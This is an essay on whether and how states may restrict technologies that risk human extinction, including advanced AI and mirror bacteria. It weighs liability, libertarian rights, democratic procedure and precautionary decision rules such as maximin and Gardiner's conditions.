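People can learn from a technology's failures only if someone survives them. When steam boilers exploded and killed people nearby, engineers examined the wreckage and built stronger boilers, but nobody would be left to do this after an extinction. Wildavsky mocked excessive caution by comparing it to a gangster film in which the boss warns that "your first mistake will be your last", but that warning would be accurate for a technology that could kill everyone.

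Wildavsky did not apply his argument to every danger. In the letter, he recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they arose. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Extinction must be among the most dangerous evils, so he had reason to support some precautions against it. He gave no rule for deciding when a danger of that size is too improbable to matter.

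He also advised diversifying. A country with many sources of energy can cope when one fails, so he opposed relying on nuclear power alone. Diversifying works when failures are local, but not when each experiment could end humanity, because every additional experiment adds a way for everyone to die.

A defender of trial and error can reply that large disasters often follow smaller ones. If a virus escapes from a laboratory and infects ten people, the authorities may close the laboratory before a worse virus escapes. Regulators can use this deliberately by requiring tests in stages. New medicines go first to a few volunteers at low doses, and more people receive them only if nothing goes badly wrong. Staged testing keeps much of what Wildavsky valued, although it is still a prior restraint if the developer needs permission for each stage. It offers little protection when the danger appears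 only at the last stage. For example, a self-copying organism might be harmless in a sealed flask but impossible to stop once it escapes.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a modern case for resilience. They argue that controls on who may have powerful AI are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and rivals can catch up within months. They prefer measures that work whatever the source of an attack, such as paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their argument is persuasive for attacks that society can survive. Their main precedent is cybersecurity, where defenders improved their systems after computer worms did billions of dollars of damage. But screening DNA orders prevents an outbreak only if it works before anyone builds the pathogen. It is therefore a form of anticipation, and also regulation if the law requires it.

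The earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a good reason to consider the harm such measures could do, but someone who doubts that AI will be normal must also weigh the risk of not taking them.

### The benefits that restrictions prevent

Max More wrote the proactionary principle after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted the use of technology to improve human beings. It was a reply to the precautionary principle, which he thought biased decisions towards the status quo. Under his principle, decision-makers should estimate what people would lose by abandoning a technology, and treat technological risks no more severely than natural ones. They should consider restrictions only when a harm has both significant probability and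 severity.

Thierer claims that if earlier generations had widely applied the precautionary principle, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. According to Econlib (2007), progress that people never see because someone prevented a change is as much a loss as the losses they do see. Regulators can easily overlook this unseen loss, because a patient who dies for lack of a drug that nobody developed does not know what he missed, while a patient injured by an approved drug may complain to a newspaper. Thierer adds that the lost technologies might have reduced other existential risks.

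A defender of regulation should agree that these losses count, but they may still be smaller than the danger. If the hypothetical technology would save 10,000 lives a year, a ten-year moratorium would lose 100,000 lives. If the moratorium permanently removed a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, it would save 800,000 present lives in expectation. It would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, as long as it removed a chance greater than one in 80,000. A permanent ban would be harder to justify, because another 10,000 lives would be lost every year.

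More's historical examples are also weaker than they look, because chlorine, electricity and X-rays never threatened to kill everyone. No historical record could include a technology that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to write it. A long run of successful inventions is therefore good evidence about ordinary dangers, but much poorer evidence about rare ones that would kill everyone.

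It is unclear what More's principle implies about extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might not count as "significant", in which case he would not consider a restriction. But he also says measures should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. If proportionality is the more basic idea, his principle supports strict limits. He also prioritizes immediate threats over distant ones and irreversible effects over temporary ones, so a danger of extinction several decades away is low priority by the first criterion and high priority by the second.

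The people who gain from a technology may not be those who suffer if it fails. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that fossil fuel companies profit from acting quickly without bearing the full burden of their pollution. More's answer is to make such companies pay. In the 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, he recommends compensation and repair instead of prohibition, and praises the common law for holding people liable in proportion to the foreseeable risk.

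### Why liability deters too little

If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to adopt every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Liability has an advantage over regulation here because no official has to know which precautions those are. But this works only if the company can pay. People take too little care when they could not pay for all the damage they might do, which the economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

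Suppose a firm worth $100 billion develops a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, and suppose each life is worth only $1 million. The expected harm and the firm's expected liability are:

- Expected harm: 0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion
- Expected liability: at most 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The firm would bear at most one eighty-thousandth of the harm it expects to cause. An extra safety system that cost $60 million and halved the danger would be worth $4 trillion to the people in danger, but it would cut the firm's expected liability by only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about profit would not buy it. Even $50 million is too high, because nobody would be left to sue and the firm's expected liability would be zero.

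The firm's owners would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful regardless of the law. But each owner would lose only their own life, while collecting a large share of the profit. American regulators usually value a life at $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying is equivalent to losing $10,000, which an owner who expected to make a billion dollars might well accept.

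Compulsory insurance could extend liability beyond the firm's own assets. An insurer would inspect the firm and charge more for dangerous work. But insurers also have limited funds. The total harm in the example is $8,000 trillion, and all the world's private wealth, very roughly $500 trillion, would cover about a sixteenth of it. Insurers also set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay, so premiums would not reflect the risk of extinction, after which nobody could file a claim. When American insurers would not fully cover reactor accidents in the 1950s, Congress required nuclear operators to buy what cover they could and capped their total liability. The alternative, forbidding any activity that nobody would insure, would have amounted to a ban.

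The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. This would punish firms for near misses, when people are still alive to sue. Suppose that such accidents are a hundred times as likely as extinction, so the chance of one is one in ten. For the firm's expected liability to match the $8 trillion expected harm, a court would have to charge it $80 trillion for a near miss. The firm has only $100 billion, so its expected liability would be at most $10 billion. That is a hundred times as much as before, and enough for the firm to buy the $60 million safety system, but only one eight-hundredth of the expected harm. The proposal also does nothing about a technology whose first serious accident kills everyone.

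### Nozick and risks that nobody can compensate

A libertarian might reply that the developer has a right to take the risk, regardless of what the law of damages can achieve. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as "side-constraints". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces this view to his claim that there are things no person or group may do to an individual. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else.

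Even Nozick's minimal state begins by restricting a risky activity. Nozick imagined people without a government paying private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates a territory. Some people refuse to join and want to enforce their own rights. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought this exposed others to enormous risks of conflict, or at least to the fear of it. The dominant agency may therefore prohibit people from enforcing their own rights, provided it compensates those it stops.

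A review in the libertarian magazine Reason describes the book's chapter on this subject as partly developing a theory of risky acts. In the chapter, Nozick asked why people may not cross one another's boundaries whenever they pay for the damage. One of his reasons was that if anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fixed payment, everybody would live in fear of it, including people who were never attacked and never paid. He then considered three ways a society could treat an act that might violate someone's rights. It could prohibit the act, permit it if the actor compensates those harmed, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

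Extinction would leave no victims to compensate, so a company would have to pay people in advance for the risk. Paying everyone for a one-in-a-million risk might cost $80 billion, which the largest companies could afford. At the same price per life, a one-in-a-thousand risk would cost $80 trillion, which no firm has, so the only remaining option would be to prohibit it. A libertarian could reply that the risk is too small to violate anyone's rights, but this assumes a threshold of probability below which risks violate no rights, and Nozick distrusted such thresholds.

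A company banned from building an extinction-threatening machine might at least demand compensation, but on Nozick's view it would probably be owed nothing. Nozick thought that those who forbid an epileptic to drive should compensate that person for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary activity on which people depend. But he did not intend this principle to cover people who play Russian roulette on others, or a firm that wants to use an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process.

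Other libertarians are less willing to restrict risks. Murray Rothbard held that people may use force in advance only against a clear and immediate threat, and that afterwards the victim must prove beyond reasonable doubt who caused the harm. A libertarian who follows him can permit risks to everyone that could never be compensated. But then nobody could stop a dangerous experiment until disaster was about to happen, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to prove who was responsible. Nozick's theory doesn't force libertarians to accept this, and he left open whether rights might be overridden to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

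### Costs of error, capture and narrow rules

The laissez-faire view fails as a reason to let developers impose serious risks of extinction, but it is much stronger as a warning about how regulation goes wrong. Thierer cites the claim that regulation ended learning by experience in American nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. If strict rules for reactors led power companies to burn more coal, then rules meant to prevent a disaster caused deaths from coal smoke.

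Established companies can also turn regulation to their advantage. A hostile blog post, *AI 2027*, cites an estimate that a single American reporting rule could require up to 1,140 hours of work from a business. That is more than half a year's work for one employee, a small burden for a large company but a heavy one for a start-up with five employees. Thierer warns that established firms exploit public fears to protect their older products. Regulators may also come to depend on those firms for information and treat them leniently, so that a licence excludes newcomers without making the most powerful developers any safer. The risk of such capture is a reason to exempt small firms whose work could not cause a catastrophe, and to have people outside the industry check the work of firms whose products could. It is not a reason to prefer lawsuits to licences, because lobbyists can influence liability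 law as well.

Defenders of laissez-faire can accept restrictions of this kind. In an interview in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, one supporter of the proactionary principle would keep precaution as a side constraint on a general freedom to innovate and put the burden of proof on those who want to enforce that constraint. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary controls to say in advance where they would stop, because otherwise each new technology could become a reason for the state to take more power.

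They also give the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. That limit is sensible for a law against terrorism, but it would not stop a well-meaning scientist from growing an organism she could not contain. A rule against extinction has to cover accidents, so it should forbid a narrow set of activities regardless of intent. It could prohibit the creation of a self-copying mirror bacterium, for example, while leaving research on individual mirror molecules alone. In the later version of his principle, More also calls for a set date on which officials must reconsider a decision, which would suit such a rule. The forbidden activity is harder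 to define this precisely for advanced AI, where the same research may produce both a useful product and a dangerous one, so McGinnis's doubts about regulators' knowledge remain a serious objection in that case.

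## The view that only a fair procedure can justify regulation

People who agree that a state may ban mirror bacteria can still disagree about who is entitled to impose the ban. On a purely procedural account, a regulation is justified by the fairness of the procedure that produced it, whatever goal it serves. A ban that citizens adopted by a fair vote would be legitimate even if the bacteria turned out to be harmless. The same ban would be illegitimate if a minister imposed it by secret decree, even if it saved everyone's life.

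### Fair bets and criminal trials

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explained the idea with gambling. If several people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final division of their money is just, whatever it is. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, because no standard apart from the bets determines the right result. A criminal trial has an independent standard for the right result, since the court should convict the defendant only if she committed the crime. Even a fair trial may convict an innocent woman, so Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice.

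If a decision about a deadly technology is like a series of bets, people can object to the outcome only by finding a fault in the procedure. But a fair vote can give the wrong answer if the decision is like a trial, where a fair procedure can still convict an innocent person. Rawls himself thought lawmaking was like a trial, because any workable constitution may produce unjust laws.

Supporters of a purely procedural account start from the fact that people disagree. Bostrom counts ten thousand trillion future lives, while Finneron-Burns thinks that people who never exist have no complaint, and neither has convinced the other. If a government closed a laboratory for Bostrom's reasons, a researcher who lost her job would have to obey a moral theory she may reasonably reject. But if she had the same say in the decision as everyone else, she could accept it as fair while thinking it mistaken.

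The same reasoning counts against developers. A company that builds a dangerous machine without asking anyone imposes its view of acceptable risk on eight billion people, who have had even less say than the researcher. So a proceduralist can't assume that the freedom to build needs no justification.

However, people also disagree about procedures. Some would let a simple majority decide, some would require two-thirds, and others would leave the matter to the market. If reasonable disagreement makes it wrong to impose a moral theory, it should also make it wrong to impose a theory of fair procedure. Proceduralists can reply that people must decide somehow, and that giving everyone an equal say favours nobody's opinions in advance. But this reply depends on the moral claim that people are equals, which proceduralists assume rather than decide by vote.

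### Discussion, voting and exchange

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a demanding democratic version in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, where participants must persuade one another with reasons rather than threats or money. Real parliaments fall short of this, so Habermas treated majority decisions as provisional, with the minority able to reopen the discussion.

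The philosopher David Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, citizens could toss a coin, which gives both sides an equal chance and costs less than an election. Hardly anyone would settle a ban on mirror bacteria this way, so people must also want a procedure that tends to decide well. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that a law has authority if it comes from a procedure that all reasonable people can accept as better than chance. Citizens should then usually obey even a mistaken law, just as a jailer should carry out an honest jury's mistaken verdict. On this middle position, the procedure as a whole must meet an independent standard, but a particular law can be binding without meeting it. Estlund lists disasters that a good procedure should help people avoid, including war, famine and genocide, and extinction would be an obvious addition.

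In the market version, voluntary exchange is the fair procedure. Hayek compared the market to a game whose results nobody can call unjust if the players kept to the rules. Nozick held that any distribution people reach by voluntary transfers from a just starting point is just. Part of this version's appeal is that no majority can overrule a minority, because a customer who dislikes the price can walk away.

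But an exchange binds only those who take part in it. When a company sells a dangerous product to a willing customer, the neighbours whom the product might kill have not agreed to the risk, and liability cannot replace their agreement if nobody would be left to sue. The company would have to buy the agreement of everyone at risk, and a single refusal would stop it. If applied strictly, the market version would therefore restrict extinction-threatening technologies more severely than any parliament is likely to.

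### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp (2024), who themselves study existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field needs democratic control. They object that it depends on the values of a small and powerful minority. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs in it. Transhumanists think it valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. This outlook explains why Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if people lived in peace and equality for a billion years.

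Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that few people share this outlook. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of the work. This is good evidence that the field is unrepresentative, but weaker evidence about what other people believe. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, nobody has asked the general public about transhumanism, and an unpopular view may still be true.

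Cremer and Kemp (2021) worry about the values of existential risk researchers because these researchers advise governments. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while her neighbour may be more afraid of faster progress. In an earlier version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp criticised Ord for recommending research on making AI safe, rather than moratoria or surveys of citizens, even though he considers AI the largest existential risk.

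Cremer and Kemp want scientists to separate the study of what could kill everyone from the ethical question of how bad that would be. They also propose recruiting a wider range of researchers, surveying citizens and holding assemblies where people from around the world can discuss the futures they prefer. They think policies that the field recommends should go through these assemblies and then be adopted only if ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk, approve them.

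One of their reasons is that humanity's future is a shared project, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling argument. Their other two reasons concern results. They think citizens will make fewer mistakes than a narrow group of experts and will block experts' more dangerous plans. This makes them closer to Estlund than to a pure proceduralist. If a committee of experts turned out to be better at preventing extinction, these two reasons would favour the committee.

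For the claim about mistakes, Cremer and Kemp cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose mathematical model shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. But everyone in the model ranks solutions the same way, so when one member finds an improvement, the others recognise it. People who disagree about how much risk to accept do not share a ranking. Cremer and Kemp have stronger evidence from history. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and voters have an obvious interest in rejecting policies that might kill them. But voters cannot draw on past experience of human extinction, as they can with famine and war.

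In the earlier version, Cremer and Kemp also conceded that most people probably agree that humanity should avoid extinction, and said the deeper disagreement was about which futures are worth protecting. This weakens the argument from disagreement, because a government can stop a laboratory from killing a farmer whether or not she believes in settling other galaxies. But people who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much risk of it to accept in return for a cure or a higher income, and a regulator has to decide how much to allow.

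### Precaution as a procedure

The precautionary principle can be a rule for choosing among options whose probabilities are unknown, but some versions concern who takes part in the choice. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers, environmentalists and others met at Wingspread in Wisconsin to define the principle. The resulting *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the parties who might be affected and considers every alternative, including taking no action. SEHN's *Precautionary Principle FAQs* connects the democratic process with a public right to informed consent, although losing a vote is not the same as consenting to the result.

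The Wingspread statement requires more than a fair procedure, because it also calls for precautions before scientists have fully established cause and effect. An open and democratic meeting that chose to do nothing about a serious threat would meet the statement's procedural requirement but violate its requirement to take precautions.

Others put more weight on how regulators learn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whiteside (2006) interprets precaution as a general norm that obliges regulators to change their methods in light of past mistakes. Arcuri (2007), in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions*, wants regulators to revisit decisions as information improves, and to combine experts' assessments with people's preferences and values. She would also divide the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity should offer some evidence that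 it might do serious harm, while its developers should provide information about it before they get approval. This would give developers a reason to investigate dangers they might otherwise prefer not to know about. But Arcuri too adds a substantive rule, that regulators should err on the side of protecting the environment when harm may be irreversible.

A procedure without such a rule may achieve little. Donati (2021), in *The precautionary principle under EU law*, explains that European decision-makers must take precaution into account but remain free to decide whether to adopt a measure. An authority could therefore carefully consider the danger of an experiment and still allow the experiment. Another problem, according to the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precautionary principle made up of procedural requirements would soon become impossible to tell apart from all the other legal,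 moral and rational rules for making decisions.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, try to keep precaution as a principle without basing public decisions on one moral theory. They argue that anyone who settles political conflicts by appealing to moral values will face the question "whose moral values?" They think political decisions should instead be based on what a community ought to do, given its own goals and the means available. Most contemporary societies want to avoid imposing risks on people without their consent, but they also have other goals, and precaution is the political requirement to reconcile these aims.

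Their main example is road traffic. States let drivers endanger people who never agreed to it, partly to make transport faster and cheaper. If precaution were a moral duty, they argue, it could not give way to such a goal, and every state that permits cars would be acting immorally. That conclusion does not follow on Hansson's account, where a moral rule can permit driving because the people at risk also benefit from a fair system of transport.

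They propose that each community democratically adopt a pattern of argument for deciding when to take precautions. In their suggested version, objectors must show that:

- the technology has a valuable purpose, which it can achieve
- it is scientifically plausible that it would cause some harm
- the harm would be significant
- there is no morally acceptable scenario in which the potential victims would knowingly consent to the risk
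- if the harm happened, the benefit would not make up for it.

If all five claims hold, the community should use a safer alternative. If none exists, it should reduce the danger to a satisfactory level, and if it can't do that, it should ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar recommend public debate about each claim because they expect it to improve decisions, and they explicitly do not treat debate as the source of legitimacy. They share the proceduralist's worry about moral disagreement but reject the conclusion that only a fair procedure can justify a rule.

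### A vote to risk everyone

Suppose a country of 60 million people holds a referendum on a technology that would make them all rich but has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The campaign is honest, every adult may vote, and 60 per cent vote in favour. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, more than the country's population, and over 99 per cent of those deaths would be abroad.

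A pure proceduralist can condemn this decision only by finding a fault in the procedure, and the obvious one is that most of the people in danger had no vote. A similar dispute over a smaller risk arose in 2001, when Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against two British nuclear plants that would release waste into the Irish Sea. Even if every British voter had approved of the plants, people on the Irish coast would still have had grounds for complaint. Habermas's principle requires that everyone a norm might affect be able to agree to it, and extinction would affect everyone.

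Suppose instead that all the world's adults vote, and 60 per cent are again in favour. Foreigners can no longer object that they weren't consulted, but children still can. At a 1 per cent risk, a ten-year-old with 65 years left to live loses about eight months of life in expectation, while a seventy-year-old with 15 years left loses about eight weeks. Parents or guardians could vote on children's behalf, though parents who want the money have a conflict of interest. Adding these votes doesn't depend on a disputed moral theory, since nearly everyone agrees that a guardian should try to keep a child alive.

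Future people are harder to include. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Wales has had one since 2016, but neither had a veto. If future people had votes in proportion to their numbers, the ten thousand trillion that Bostrom estimates would always be able to outvote the living, whom they outnumber by more than a million to one. With one seat in a parliament of 600, they would almost never affect the result. Someone therefore has to decide how much their interests should count before the vote.

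It is also unclear how a representative of future people should vote. Future people will exist only if the technology doesn't kill everyone, and in that case they will presumably enjoy its benefits. They would therefore have reason to be glad that the voters took the risk, and a representative who served only them would vote to take it. To vote against it, she would have to count people who might have existed but never will, or hold that humanity itself is worth preserving. Either way, she needs a further-loss view, so adding her to the procedure brings back the moral dispute that the procedure was supposed to avoid.

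Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar do not need representatives, because their fourth claim concerns what victims would accept in a morally acceptable scenario. They say it is wrong to expose others to consequences if it is "unthinkable for us" that those people would find them acceptable, so nobody has to know what future people will prefer. But people differ in what they find unthinkable. The 60 per cent of voters who found the risk acceptable for themselves in the referendum may easily imagine that their descendants would agree.

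### The proceduralist's best reply

The best reply is that some decisions destroy the conditions that make a vote fair. A majority may not take away the minority's right to vote, because the minority can accept defeat only if it can argue again and perhaps win next time. Extinction would take that chance away from everyone, so no majority can authorise a serious risk of it. A proceduralist can make this argument without deciding what future lives are worth.

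This is a good reason to reject the 1 per cent gamble, but the idea of a fair procedure doesn't determine how large a risk must be before it counts as serious. If even the smallest risk counted, voters would have nothing left to decide. Voters can't set the limit themselves, because the 60 per cent who want the technology could set it at 2 per cent and so allow the gamble.

The reply also leaves out most of what is wrong with killing eight billion people, because their deaths matter more than the loss of future elections. If the end of democratic discussion were the only thing wrong with extinction, a comfortable dictatorship that lasted forever would be just as bad.

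A proceduralist who accepts these points can adopt what Rawls called quasi-pure procedural justice. On this view, a law is just if it falls within a permitted range and people adopt it by a fair procedure. The right not to be killed, or the first of Brownsword's duties, could set the range and exclude the 1 per cent gamble. Voters would still choose between a strict licence and a moratorium, for example, or decide how to compensate workers whose laboratories close. This account is no longer purely procedural, but it still explains why a government that is right about the danger may not impose whichever restriction it prefers.

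### When experts and the public disagree

Voters and experts may disagree about how dangerous a technology is. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote can answer a factual question very reliably. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is only 49 per cent, the majority will be wrong about as often. Few voters know any immunology, so on a question about mirror bacteria, a shared misunderstanding could leave a large majority confident in the wrong answer.

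Estlund accepts that some people know more than others but denies that this alone gives them authority to rule. A doctor may know what is best for a patient and still need her permission to operate. A sensible division of labour would let citizens decide how much risk is acceptable while experts estimate how much there is. Suppose citizens have agreed to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from any new technology. If biologists put the risk from an experiment at one in a hundred, regulators should apply the citizens' limit and forbid it, even if most voters think the biologists are exaggerating.

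This works less well when experts disagree, as AI researchers do. Regulators then have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Since that depends partly on which mistake would be worse, it is a judgement about values, and citizens should have a say.

Citizens may also be more cautious than experts. Cremer and Kemp note that many people think citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They use this to show that the public doesn't ignore catastrophic risks, but it also shows that democratic control may lead to bans on technologies that experts consider safe. Some of this caution is legitimate, since citizens may understand a risk and refuse to bear it for somebody else's profit. When the caution comes from a factual mistake, a ban may be fair to the voters and still lead to the deaths of patients who needed the technology.

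A citizens' assembly might reduce such mistakes, because its members question experts before they vote. Cremer and Kemp report that people often become more concerned and more willing to act after discussing a danger in detail, and that assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping new policies. But greater concern doesn't prove better judgement, and members who have never studied the subject depend heavily on the experts they hear. Organisers should therefore let both developers and critics of a technology choose some of the speakers.

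## How to act when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

When nobody knows how likely a technology is to kill everyone, expected values are of little use. Supporters of precautionary principles think a government may still act against a serious threat, and some think it must. They disagree about how serious the threat and how good the evidence has to be, and about what the government should do.

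### The Rio and Wingspread principles

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread statement goes further by calling for precautions against uncertain threats, including threats to human health, even if the harm would not be serious or the precautions are not cost-effective.

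The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay but doesn't require action. As Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), someone who takes no precautions still complies with the principle as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could say it lacks the money instead. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions of the principle trivial, because everyone already accepts that precautions don't need absolute proof.

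In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel interprets the Rio Declaration as requiring governments to avoid any decision-making method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so governments should not rely on it where nobody can supply them. This restriction matters because officials have often treated missing proof as a reason to wait.

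Wingspread has the opposite problem. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating a technology and leaving it alone both carry some risk to health. A ban on a pesticide might protect farm workers but also reduce a harvest. The economist Alan Randall replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Sunstein wrongly assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. A principle limited to extinction avoids most of the difficulty, because hardly any safety measure could kill everyone, though some conceivably could.

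The Wingspread statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Its defenders ask for proof up to some standard short of perfect safety. When the probability is unknown, who bears the burden may determine whether the state allows the technology. Suppose the standard is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and nobody can show whether the actual chance is higher or lower. The state will then forbid the technology if the developer bears the burden and allow it if the objector does. A developer could not safely rely on trials, so she would have to explain why the disaster can't happen, for example by showing that her engineered bacterium dies without a nutrient that exists only in her laboratory.

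### Choosing by the worst outcome

Several philosophers have tried to make precaution precise with a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Consider again the hypothetical technology that would save 10,000 lives a year, but suppose that nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is deadly |
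|---|---|---|
| **Allow it** | 10,000 lives saved a year | Everyone dies |
| **Forbid it** | 10,000 patients die a year | 10,000 patients die a year |

The worst outcome of allowing the technology is that everyone dies, while the worst outcome of forbidding it is that patients it could have saved die. Maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, therefore favours forbidding it. The state doesn't need to know any probabilities, or even measure how bad each outcome is, because it only has to rank them.

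As a general rule, however, maximin is far too cautious. It would rule out crossing a road to see a friend, because crossing could be fatal. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the second option were 99 per cent likely to yield 15.

Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, a rule that also takes account of lost benefits. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome possible in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, forbidding a safe technology loses 10,000 lives a year, while allowing a deadly one kills nearly eight billion people, so this rule also favours a ban.

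Maximin and minimax regret can conflict, as in Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or the lake might recover or die whatever anyone does. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they do nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 if they add it and 7 if they don't, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly precautionary answer. Steel objects that precaution can't be the same thing as two rules that contradict each other.

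### Gardiner's conditions

John Rawls used maximin in a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He did not recommend it for everyday choices. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), adapted Rawls's reasoning to environmental threats and limited maximin to choices that meet four conditions:

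- Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the available estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of a family that buys insurance, spending money it would hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not bear.

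A more profitable games console that might cause extinction would probably meet these conditions, if the danger was realistic. A life-saving drug might not meet the second, because patients care very much about surviving. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the second condition to hold when no gain could make up for the worst outcome. On his reading even the drug might qualify, but a regulator who thinks no benefit can outweigh extinction is close to giving survival strict priority.

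The first and last conditions also seem to conflict, because someone who knew nothing about a danger's probability could not call it realistic. They are best read as describing people who have some evidence but cannot turn it into a reliable number. Virologists may know that a pathogen could escape from a laboratory, but not whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary, because a utilitarian who treats unknown outcomes as equally likely reaches the same decisions. In the table, she would give the technology an even chance of being deadly and forbid it. But the probability she assigns depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she splits "deadly" into "deadly through disease" and "deadly through famine", the chance of extinction rises from one half to two thirds, although she has learned nothing new. Hansson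 uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainties as if they were the known odds of a casino.

Steel instead objects that Gardiner's conditions describe a choice so easy that many rules lead to the same answer, and therefore don't show which rule to follow when safety requires large sacrifices. Sunstein likewise thinks it is obvious that people should avoid a catastrophe when doing so requires giving up almost nothing, but he finds this unhelpful because real policies usually involve hard trade-offs.

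Steigleder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about climate change. They argue that precautionary principles appeal to philosophers as a way to avoid the difficult ethics of risk, but that this works only where preventing the catastrophe is cheap and safe. The people in Rawls's thought experiment choose between two clearly described societies, and the worst position in one of them is acceptable. Governments trying to prevent climate change have no such choice, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like. Strict rules may also drive polluting industries abroad, or lead voters to elect a government that does nothing.

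Maximin is a much weaker justification for a worldwide moratorium on a broad field of research than for a ban on one dangerous experiment when a safer experiment would answer the same question. Under a moratorium, the research could move abroad and the lost benefits might be enormous.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule covers Gardiner's cases. It uses examples from navigation to show that precaution consists of many practices, each suited to a different stage between encountering a difficulty and resolving it. A regulator might therefore need one standard for when to inspect a laboratory and another for when to close it.

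### Shue and Sunstein on catastrophe

Henry Shue, whose earlier work limited basic rights to protection against standard threats, proposed a test for unfamiliar threats in "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010). He argued that people must act promptly when the possible loss is massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the likelihood of the loss passes a threshold because people understand the mechanism that would cause it and can see the conditions for that mechanism accumulating. When all three conditions hold, people should ignore further questions about probability.

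*Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue, 2015) defends these conditions by pointing out that a disaster may be likely even if its probability is unknown. Because the loss would be so terrible, people should keep reducing its probability until further reductions cost too much, or until they find compelling evidence that it was low all along.

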